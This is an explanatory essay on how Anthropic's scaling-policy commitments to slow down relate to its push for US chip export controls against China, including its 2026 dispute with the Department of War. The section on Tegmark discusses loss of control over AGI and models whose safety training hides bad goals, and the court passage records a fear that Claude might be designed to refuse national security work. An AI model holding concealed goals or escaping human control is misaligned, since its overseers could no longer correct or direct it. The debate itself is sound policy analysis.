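# Anthropic's Position on AI Competition with China and Its Commitment to Scale Cautiously

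## Anthropic's safety policy and its China policy in outline

Anthropic is an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholder returns. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, justifies the company's existence by arguing that if one developer builds powerful AI carefully and still does well in the market, others will copy its safety practices to win staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top".

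Anthropic has promised to hold back models that it cannot make safe, and since September 2026 Amodei has asked the whole industry to slow down. The company has also urged the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, mainly by keeping China from getting the best computer chips. Together, these positions can look like advice to slow down and speed up at the same time.

### Frontier models and the chips behind them

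Both policies concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the model can find weaknesses in software and chain them together on its own. The makers of the Firefox browser, who had access to it, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers and governments would also value this skill, so models like this come up in arguments about both safety and China.

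Compute is the computing power, supplied by advanced chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. To train a model, a developer passes an enormous quantity of text and other data through it, using thousands of chips at once, and adjusts its parameters (the internal numbers that determine its output) a little each time. Running the finished model also takes chips every time a user asks it a question. Researchers draw on the same supply because they find better training methods largely by running experiments, so a developer short of compute has to limit some of these uses.

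Anthropic attributes most of the past gains in AI capability to developers using more compute. Better methods also help, but they multiply the effect of the chips rather than replace them. In an example from a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer that triples both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms ends up with nine times the effective scale. Talent, data and electricity matter too, and Anthropic grants that China has plenty of all three. Chips differ because a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries make the best ones, or the machines that produce them, so governments there have some say over who gets them.

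### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's published, voluntary policy on the safeguards it will apply as its models become more dangerous. It covers only catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous capabilities and hold back any model that had one until matching safeguards were in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes this last requirement as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

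The RSP groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are stricter for models with more dangerous capabilities. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help someone with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic screens conversations with these models for dangerous content, using separate programs called classifiers. It also vets users it exempts from this screening, pays outsiders who find ways around it, and protects the models' parameters from theft.

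At first, an ASL could describe either a model or a set of safeguards. Since October 2024 it has meant only safeguards, and since early 2026 Anthropic has used the levels only for protections it already has in place. For more capable future models, Anthropic now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is under control, because it found that fixing a list of required controls in advance was too rigid.

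That change came with a complete rewrite of the policy, version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and its firmest promises to delay a model depend on where its rivals stand. It also publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets, not hard commitments. It remains free to pause in any other circumstances, as it clarified in April after readers found the wording unclear.

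Anthropic can also change the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. Any claim about what the RSP promises needs a date, because the company has issued five versions in 2026 alone. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as current.

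### US export controls on chips

The export controls in this debate are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and decides on licenses for the goods they cover. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, traces the bureau's expansion of these controls to October 2022 and describes it as coming "in fits and starts".

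The controls allow some chip exports. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has begun shipping its powerful H200 to China, but that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that exports so far were "minimal". Kessler also pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

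In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic complained that US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. At the time, a Chinese company could rent time on restricted chips in a Southeast Asian data center. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security acted to restrict such access with an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires exporters to get a license for chips bound for any overseas data center that supplies large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Unless the buyer is an American company, exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted.

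### Distillation and open-weight models

Besides acquiring more chips, a developer can build a strong model through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "distillation attack" for distillation done covertly and against the owner's terms, and it accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. Distillation lets a developer recover part of what a rival spent heavily to build, though Anthropic notes that it still requires a certain minimum of compute. It also requires access to the stronger model's outputs, so outsiders cannot distill a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself.

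An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run it and remove its safeguards. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Much of the RSP would make little sense if it did, because a classifier that screens conversations on Anthropic's own service cannot screen those with a copy running on other people's machines. Chinese labs often publish their models' weights, though Anthropic thinks they have begun to keep their best models private.

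### The two strands since 2023

For most of this period Anthropic argued for its safety and China policies in separate documents, though Amodei has long treated the two as related. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he lists export controls next to transparency laws among the early measures that safety advocates pursued because little else seemed possible. The two essays on pacing (deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve) address both policies together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress across the industry. He also asked Washington not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

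| Date | Safety and pace | China and chips |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic issues the first RSP | – |
| October 2024 | – | Amodei, in "Machines of Loving Grace", urges democracies to secure a lead in AI |
| January 2025 | – | Amodei defends export controls in an essay on the Chinese developer DeepSeek |
| September 2025 | – | Anthropic bars Chinese-owned companies from its services |
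| February 2026 | Anthropic rewrites the RSP (version 3.0) | – |
| May 2026 | – | Anthropic's paper on 2028 calls for tighter chip controls |
| September 2026 | Amodei's first pacing essay calls for slower progress | The same essay opposes chip sales to China |
| November 2026 | Amodei's second pacing essay proposes legal speed limits | The same essay reaffirms export controls |

Anthropic took action of its own alongside the last entry. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that the company had delayed pre-training, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters for any argument about a lead because a training delay slows Anthropic's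 development of new models, while a release delay affects only who can use them.

### What a conflict would consist of

The question is whether Anthropic can coherently and in good faith urge the United States to stay ahead of China while promising to hold back its own unsafe models and asking the industry to slow down.

Anthropic's China policy concerns the lead of American developers as a group over Chinese ones, whereas the RSP binds only Anthropic, so the effect of a slowdown on that lead depends on who slows down. If Anthropic held a model back for three months and OpenAI and Google did not, the American lead might not shrink at all, and Anthropic would bear most of the loss. A slowdown across the whole American industry would reduce the lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or something else, such as a chip shortage, held them back.

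"Conflict" can also mean several things. Two positions are logically inconsistent if nobody could act on both. Anthropic's positions would be inconsistent in this sense only if both were absolute, something like "China must never draw level" and "we will never proceed without adequate safeguards, whatever others do". Anthropic could not act on both if the safeguards were late, a Chinese developer was close behind, and no other American company could keep the lead. An exception to either one would remove the contradiction, but that promise would then cover fewer cases. Whether Anthropic is inconsistent in this sense depends mostly on its exact words.

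A weaker charge is that the two policies are in practical tension, meaning that both are possible but pursuing one makes the other harder. Amodei admits to a version of this in the November essay, writing that a company can pull others toward better practice with more force when it leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". How bad the tension is depends on facts that close reading can't establish, such as how many months of lead exist, how many a pause would use up, and how Chinese developers and the Chinese government would respond. The two policies could even help each other, as Anthropic believes, if a comfortable lead removes the pressure to cut corners.

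A separate question is whether Anthropic is sincere. Chip controls hamper its Chinese competitors, and a slowdown may suit whichever company is in front, so an outsider can reasonably wonder whether the stated reasons are the real ones. Knowing the company's motives would not settle whether its policies are right or consistent with each other. The evidence that bears on motive is what a company gives up. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, and Lotz notes that the company acknowledges that slowing down puts it at a competitive disadvantage. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on news of the November delay, so investors do not seem to have been put off. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than it first appears, though a single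 day's trading is a poor guide to how much it will eventually hurt the company.

### The main camps

Anthropic and its defenders hold that a secure lead over China makes caution possible. Others think any slowdown helps Beijing, a view represented by *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead more asserted than demonstrated and asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company offering to set the pace is winning the commercial race. Anthropic also faces mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Nolan says the company once counted as its closest ally. According to Stan, the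 Chinese government dismissed the September plan as a Cold War script.

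## Why Anthropic says democracies must lead

Anthropic's case for a lead over China is more about governments than companies. Amodei expects AI to determine which countries hold power and how tightly rulers can control their people, so he wants elected governments to have the strongest systems first. He has argued this in several essays since October 2024, but his stated goal has changed between them, and some criticism of the early version no longer applies to the later ones.

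### From the entente to the coalition

"Machines of Loving Grace", the earliest of these essays, is mostly about the good that AI could do. Amodei expected AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he did not expect it to advance democracy and peace in the same way. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes his reason, which is that human conflict has two sides and AI can help either one.

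Amodei therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would get ahead in AI and use its advantage to win over the rest of the world. Tegmark (2024) quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* before attacking it. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would then turn its advantage into military superiority, while offering the benefits of AI to countries that backed its strategy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition and taking the deal. Amodei wrote that, at best, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell.

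In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned to the dangers of AI and devoted a chapter to people who might use it to seize or keep power. He worried most about swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance that reads every message, personalized propaganda, and AI advice on strategy, which he called a "virtual Bismarck". Among the likely culprits, he ranked the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first, followed by democracies with strong AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centers, and AI companies. His remedies included arming democracies with AI and denying chips to China, but also strictly limiting what democracies may do with AI at home. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

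By June 2026, in "Policy on the AI Exponential", the entente had become a "global coalition" with a working program. Amodei gave it six operating goals:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among members, and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate rules on AI's biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies face compatible standards;
- spread AI's economic and medical benefits within the coalition;
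- defend one another with AI, and against adversaries' AI;
- reject AI-powered repression, and adopt safeguards against it at home;
- cooperate on economic policy, since a jobs crisis in one country can spread to others.

Members would keep full authority over their own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit any country willing to meet its standards, ideally the whole world eventually. This offer is softer than the one in 2024, which required adversaries to give up competing. The CCP would still find it hard to accept, because under the fifth goal it would have to dismantle much of its surveillance state. In January, Amodei had also raised, without quite endorsing, the idea that autocracy is no longer an acceptable form of government once powerful AI exists.

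### The argument, and how large a lead it needs

Put together, the essays and Anthropic's policy papers make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power.
2. It will free rulers from depending on human enforcers, so repression could become permanent.
3. The CCP is the regime best placed to use AI in this way.
4. Therefore democracies should lead in AI.

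"Lead" could mean several things. Parity means both sides have AI of about the same strength. Deterrence can work with less than parity, because a weaker country can hold off a stronger one if it can still do unacceptable damage, for example with a small nuclear arsenal. Leadership means being months or years ahead while the other side still has capable systems. Dominance means being so far ahead that the other side has to accept the leader's terms.

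Amodei considered parity and deterrence in the January essay and thought neither was safe enough. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a small lead between near-equals could keep growing. Even a stable balance could leave the world split into blocs whose rulers nobody can overthrow. Deterrence could fail because powerful AI might find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. A country might also fall to surveillance and propaganda without any clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. Amodei granted that the nuclear deterrent may still work, but did not want to rely on it.

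The 2024 essay calls for a coalition of democracies to achieve dominance. The coalition's first advantage might be temporary, but the democracies would use it to gain "robust military superiority" and a "durable advantage", phrases quoted in Nonzero's *Dario Amodei Isn’t the Hero We Need*. Nonzero calls this strategy "completely bonkers", though it accepts that Amodei's concern about authoritarianism is sincere. In January 2026 the goal was still dominance, now called "predominance", but with the more defensive purpose of containing autocracies and limiting their abuses.

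Anthropic's May 2026 paper calls for leadership and is the only one of these texts to give a figure, a lead of 12 to 24 months over Chinese labs by 2028. In it, Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it expects the competition to continue with no finish line. The June essay discusses containing and outcompeting repressive regimes, which could mean either leadership or dominance.

These two goals are closer than they sound. In June, Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing a Second World War army. In the better of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, American models lead by up to two years, the gap is growing, and the American advantage is "overwhelming" enough to deter aggression. If Amodei's comparison is roughly right, a country in that position could soon reach dominance.

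The argument also gives a reason to seek dominance. The first premise supports leadership because military contests depend on relative strength. The second premise does not support leadership by itself, because a government needs only a good enough model to watch its own citizens, who will have nothing to match it. In Anthropic's better scenario, China gets the capabilities of 2028's leading American models in 2029 or 2030, which would delay automated repression inside China by a year or two. To prevent that repression, the coalition would have to keep powerful AI from the Chinese government indefinitely or be strong enough to tell that government how to use it.

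### Whether AI decides who holds power

Amodei calls powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In the June essay he imagines 100 million of these geniuses and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. Anthropic adds that such abilities would reach the battlefield quickly, because a government that controls a new model can put it to use in weeks. The company's best evidence is the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

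This is persuasive for hacking, where a few months' head start decides whether defenders can repair their software before attackers have the same tool. But the outcome of a war depends on more than technology. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars, largely because those opponents were willing to fight for longer. Amodei would reply that no army has yet faced a gap like the one he describes. He may be right, but then his premise is a forecast about AI that does not exist yet, which past wars can neither confirm nor refute.

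Bauschard also asks what the lead is supposed to be in. Anthropic says the competition has four fronts. The most important, in its view, is the intelligence of the models. The others are how well a country adopts AI at home, how widely the world uses its AI, and how stable it stays during the economic upheaval. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

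That concession weakens the first premise. If faster adoption can outweigh a gap in capability, a lead of months in model capability does not decide who holds power. The concession also makes it hard to say when democracies would be far enough ahead, because Anthropic gives a target for intelligence but none for the other three fronts.

### Repression without enforcers

The worry that rulers could replace human enforcers with machines is older than today's AI. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on an international relations blog, pointed out that a ruler normally needs a large police force or militia and has to keep paying it. A ruler who could automate the job would have a strong reason to do so. Amodei focuses more on conscience than money, because there are limits to how cruel people are willing to be, and machines need not have them. In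 Romania in 1989, for instance, the dictatorship collapsed within days once the army changed sides, which an army of obedient drones would not do.

Anthropic's main evidence is Xinjiang, the region in western China where the state has used facial recognition, biometric records and communications surveillance against ethnic minorities. The company describes this as repression on a scale that people alone could not manage. But the campaign has also employed a great many police officers and camp guards, so it shows AI extending their reach rather than replacing them.

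*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, casts more doubt on how well such systems work. It describes "threshold whiplash", a cycle in which the Chinese authorities tighten controls around sensitive moments, then loosen them abruptly and repair the damage with propaganda. Its example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. In November 2022, protesters against the lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which were awkward to suppress because they contained no forbidden words. Beijing, also under economic and administrative strain, announced a sweeping easing of the rules on December 7.

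This is weak evidence against Amodei's fear about surveillance. He has in mind a system that infers disloyalty from everything a person says and does, and such a system would easily recognize a blank sheet of paper as dissent. The economic strain is a better counterexample, because a government with perfect surveillance could still be unable to afford its own policy. AI will probably make repression cheaper and harder to resist. The claim that it would make repression permanent is a guess, but the consequences would be terrible if it is right.

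### Why China, and whether autocracies threaten others

Amodei puts the CCP first because, he argues, no other government combines AI labs close to the best in the world, autocratic rule, and a working high-tech surveillance state. The CCP also exports surveillance tools to other autocrats. He says he has no animosity toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

In response to that last remark, critics argue that if the main victims of Chinese repression are Chinese, the repression is a reason to sympathize with them but does not show that China endangers other countries. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, called Amodei's picture of good democracies against bad autocracies shockingly simplistic. It noted that the United States had itself just invaded one country and was trying to starve another into submission.

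Anthropic's evidence about China's conduct abroad describes things that powerful states of every kind do. Chinese state hackers break into foreign companies and government agencies, and the Chinese military is buying commercial AI models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic's own terms for the US military allowed offensive cyber operations. Amodei's January essay recommends that democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which a Chinese official could fairly call aggressive.

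Amodei's better argument holds whatever the CCP intends. If only one government had powerful AI, other countries would be at its mercy, and they would have more to fear from a government that no court, legislature or election can restrain. This is a reasonable case against letting any unchecked government get far ahead. It is narrower than the argument about good and bad regimes because it depends on the checks being real, including in the United States.

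### Tegmark's objection: the winner may not control the AI

All of this assumes that whoever builds the strongest AI will be able to direct it. Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks this is false. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and he argues that developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it. In his view, most safety training teaches a model not to say bad things, rather than not to have bad goals. A country that scales up quickly will therefore probably have AGI before it has a reliable way to control it.

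Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line. Both lose because neither can control the machine that one of them has built, so it makes no difference whether the builder was a democracy. Tegmark also challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He does not believe any company that says it has a plan but must keep it from competitors, because a company that lost the race would want the winner to have the plan.

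Amodei agrees that people could lose control of AI. According to Tegmark, he and Amodei differ over how likely this is. A commenter on Tegmark's essay said the crux is whether loss of control is a greater danger than lasting authoritarianism. Suppose, using invented numbers, that going faster raises the chance that democracies build powerful AI first from 65 to 90 percent, but lowers the chance that they can control it from 90 to 60 percent. The chance of both then falls from about 59 to 54 percent. If going faster lowered the chance of control only to 75 percent, the chance of both would rise to about 68 percent, and going faster would be the better choice. Nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

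Tegmark would rather have countries develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular goals, under national safety standards like those for drugs and airplanes. Developers of AGI would have to wait until they could give quantitative guarantees of safety. He expects the United States and China each to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then harmonize them and press other countries to follow. This depends on both governments believing that uncontrolled AGI would hurt the country that built it. A government that believed it could keep control would have a reason to skip the rules.

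Amodei has since moved closer to Tegmark's position. In 2024 he called for democracies to scale quickly, but in his pacing essays he reverses that while keeping the chip controls. In the June essay, he also follows the example of aviation safety, proposing that outside experts test the most powerful models for several dangers, including loss of control, and that the government be able to block a release. The two still differ on the burden of proof. Amodei would let a model go ahead unless testers find an unacceptable risk, whereas Tegmark would stop AGI, including its development, until the developer has shown it to be safe. Tegmark's objection is therefore stronger against the 2024 entente than against what Anthropic now proposes, although a slower race toward AI that nobody can control would still end badly.

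### When the democracy is the problem: the Department of War dispute

A month after Amodei ranked democracies second among the threats, Anthropic was in open conflict with the US government. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which both sides accept.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the military used the model.

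In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its reasons were partly technical, since it did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was never written to address, so requiring uses to be lawful would not restrict them much.

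On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage national security systems. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential and let the government compel Anthropic to supply it. Amodei refused, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

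The courts have split over the designation, which the government made under two different laws:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 8 | A federal appeals court in Washington, DC declines to pause one designation; a California judge has already blocked the broader ban |
| August 27 | The California court rules that the government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views |
| September 25 | The Washington appeals court upholds the other designation, 2–1 |
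| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The California court found that the government's case had narrowed to a lack of "trust" based on Anthropic's criticism in the press. It noted that, after announcing the ban, officials kept negotiating a contract with the company they had portrayed as a potential saboteur. In April, the Washington court refused to intervene early but accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September, it ruled for the government, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work.

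Anthropic argues in its petition that this reasoning gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse judged that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed similar rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). As of September 11, the military was about to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, without waiting for the litigation to end (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

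The department also had a democratic argument. An elected president appoints the people who run the military, and nobody elected Anthropic. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, the interviewer told Amodei that the Pentagon said it had agreed in principle to both restrictions. If so, the two sides disagreed less about surveillance and killer drones than about who could forbid them. Hegseth had said that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. Anthropic's May paper places responsibility for the most advanced AI with "democratically elected governments", such as the one Hegseth answered to.

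Amodei partly agreed. He said that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier. A company that declines to sell something has not vetoed its use if the buyer can buy it elsewhere. This defense would be weaker if every frontier developer set the same terms, because a few executives would then decide what the military may do. Amodei includes AI companies in his own list of threats for much the same reason.

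In Anthropic's argument, "democratic" can therefore mean either that elected officials decide or that laws, courts and individual rights limit what any official may do. The second premise depends on the latter meaning, because an elected government that automated surveillance and force would also no longer rely on people who might refuse its orders. The dispute gives Anthropic some support here. An American company publicly defied its government, sued it and won in one court, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese lab doing the same to the People's Liberation Army. But the protection was slow and partial. The California court took six months to reach a final judgment, the Washington court has so far sided with the government, and the military has other suppliers who, by Hegseth's account, never raised such concerns.

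Amodei wrote the June essay while the case was going on, and it nearly settles which meaning he intends. He says coalition members must have safeguards similar to those he lists for democracies. Courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, and police should not use them domestically. People facing government action should have AI as capable as the government's. The government should also no longer be able to buy Americans' personal data in bulk and analyze it. American law still allows those purchases, so the United States, which is supposed to lead the coalition, does not yet meet the standards for joining it. The export controls Anthropic supports do not depend on the United States meeting those standards.

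## How chip export controls are meant to keep the lead

Anthropic's preferred way of keeping democracies ahead is to limit China's supply of chips. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that China added over ten times as much electricity generating capacity as the United States in 2024 but "meaningfully lags only on compute" (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). He therefore called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable" factor in whether China catches up.

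This policy came into question in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and had apparently cost very little. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. About a week later, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training made the controls more important.

### Why cheaper training raises spending

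Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better at a wide range of tasks as developers train them with more compute. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent.

Developers also keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, which Amodei calls compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 halves the cost of reaching any given level of ability, so solving 40 percent of the tasks takes $5 million instead of $10 million. Most multipliers are small, around 1.2, but occasionally someone finds a tenfold one. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms together gave a gain of about 1.68 times a year. By 2025 he guessed it was about 4 times a year, which would cut that cost by three quarters every year.

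Amodei says that when training becomes more efficient, developers spend the same money on a smarter model instead of spending less, because a smarter model is worth so much more to them. Suppose an American developer can spend $100 million and a Chinese one $10 million, and their models solve 60 and 40 percent of the tasks. If both learn to train ten times more efficiently, their models solve 80 and 60 percent. The gap stays the same because it depends on the ratio between their budgets, which hasn't changed. A Chinese developer can close the gap with a trick that the Americans lack, but Amodei expects such tricks to spread quickly.

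Sometimes developers also find something new to scale. Until 2023 they mostly scaled pretraining on text from the internet. In 2024 they added a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers and learns to reason at length before answering. Companies had spent so little on this stage that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, and several of them could produce similarly good models for a while. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly as budgets for the new stage rose into the hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

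All this supports using chip controls to keep the best model in American hands much more strongly than it supports using them to stop China from reaching any particular level of capability. If training costs fall fourfold a year, a model that takes a million chips to train today will take 250,000 next year and about 62,000 the year after. Amodei doubts that anyone designed the controls to stop China from getting "a few tens of thousands of chips". By his figures, the controls can delay a given ability by roughly two years. A delay that long would be useful against hackers but would do little about automated repression.

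### DeepSeek's costs and chips

Amodei granted that DeepSeek's engineers had made real advances, mostly in V3, the pretrained model on which they built R1. But he thought people were comparing the wrong numbers. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions, not billions, to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, and it still led on many tests. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to the performance of US models 7 to 10 months older, for a good deal less money.

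Amodei then checked whether the saving was unusual. On the fourfold trend, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three or four times less. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by a factor of two on the scaling curve on an estimate generous to DeepSeek, so a cost about eight times lower would have been normal. If "a few tens of millions" means about $30 million, DeepSeek's $6 million was only five times lower. What he considered new was that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected saving.

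The $6 million also covered only training one model, not the research behind it. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, worth about $1 billion. Amodei guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major American AI companies had. If so, DeepSeek was never very short of chips, and its success is not evidence that a developer can manage without them.

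His figures are fairly consistent with each other. If costs fall fourfold a year, a lag of 7 to 10 months corresponds to having 2.2 to 3.2 times less compute, which is close to the shortage he guessed. This is a weak check, since two of the numbers are guesses and the third is a competitor's judgment of DeepSeek's model. The figures also imply that, more than two years after the first controls, the American lead over DeepSeek was still under a year.

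### One bloc or two

Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He thought it would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips by then, but considered it an open question whether China would.

If China could get the chips, Amodei wrote, the world would be "bipolar", and he did not expect it to stay balanced. Even with AI of equal strength, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and it has a large industrial base to build what the AI designs. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a time, because only the United States and its allies would have such powerful models. They might then turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

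A forum post, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, objects that China and several others could steal the first such models almost immediately, but adds that they probably wouldn't have enough chips to run them. Amodei's "country of geniuses" consists of millions of copies working at once, and stealing a model does not provide the hardware to run that many. Chip controls would therefore still matter if China stole, distilled or downloaded a model.

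But controls this broad also restrict uses that Amodei says he wants China to have. In a footnote he writes that the goal is to prevent military dominance, and that everyone should benefit from AI in science and medicine. Chinese hospitals and the Chinese army draw on the same national supply of chips, so a cap on the total affects both. Chinese researchers could in principle use American models instead, but Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from using Claude, and Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider similar restrictions across the industry. ChinaTalk raised the tension between export controls and AI's wider benefits with Amodei in a February 2025 interview.

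### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Amodei had argued for stronger controls a few weeks before DeepSeek's release, in an op-ed with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. In March 2025, in its submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic recommended banning exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules for China. It also recommended requiring governments to sign agreements with Washington before their countries could host very large numbers of American chips.

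In April 2025 Anthropic defended the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last days. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as a worldwide tiered licensing system for chips, with new controls on some model weights. Countries that accepted security conditions could still have bought the chips needed for large clusters, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law summary. Anthropic wanted the new administration to keep the rule, allow fewer sales without a license and spend more on enforcement. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the administration said it would not enforce the rule.

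Chhabra made four requests to the Senate that December. The government should keep its chip controls strict, and in particular block sales to China of chips like the H200, which come close to Nvidia's newest generation, Blackwell. It should get allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. It should stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips and frontier models remotely. And it should work with allies on voluntary standards for trustworthy AI. Chhabra warned that if AI progress continued, relaxing the chip controls would look as foolish as admitting China to the World Trade Organization.

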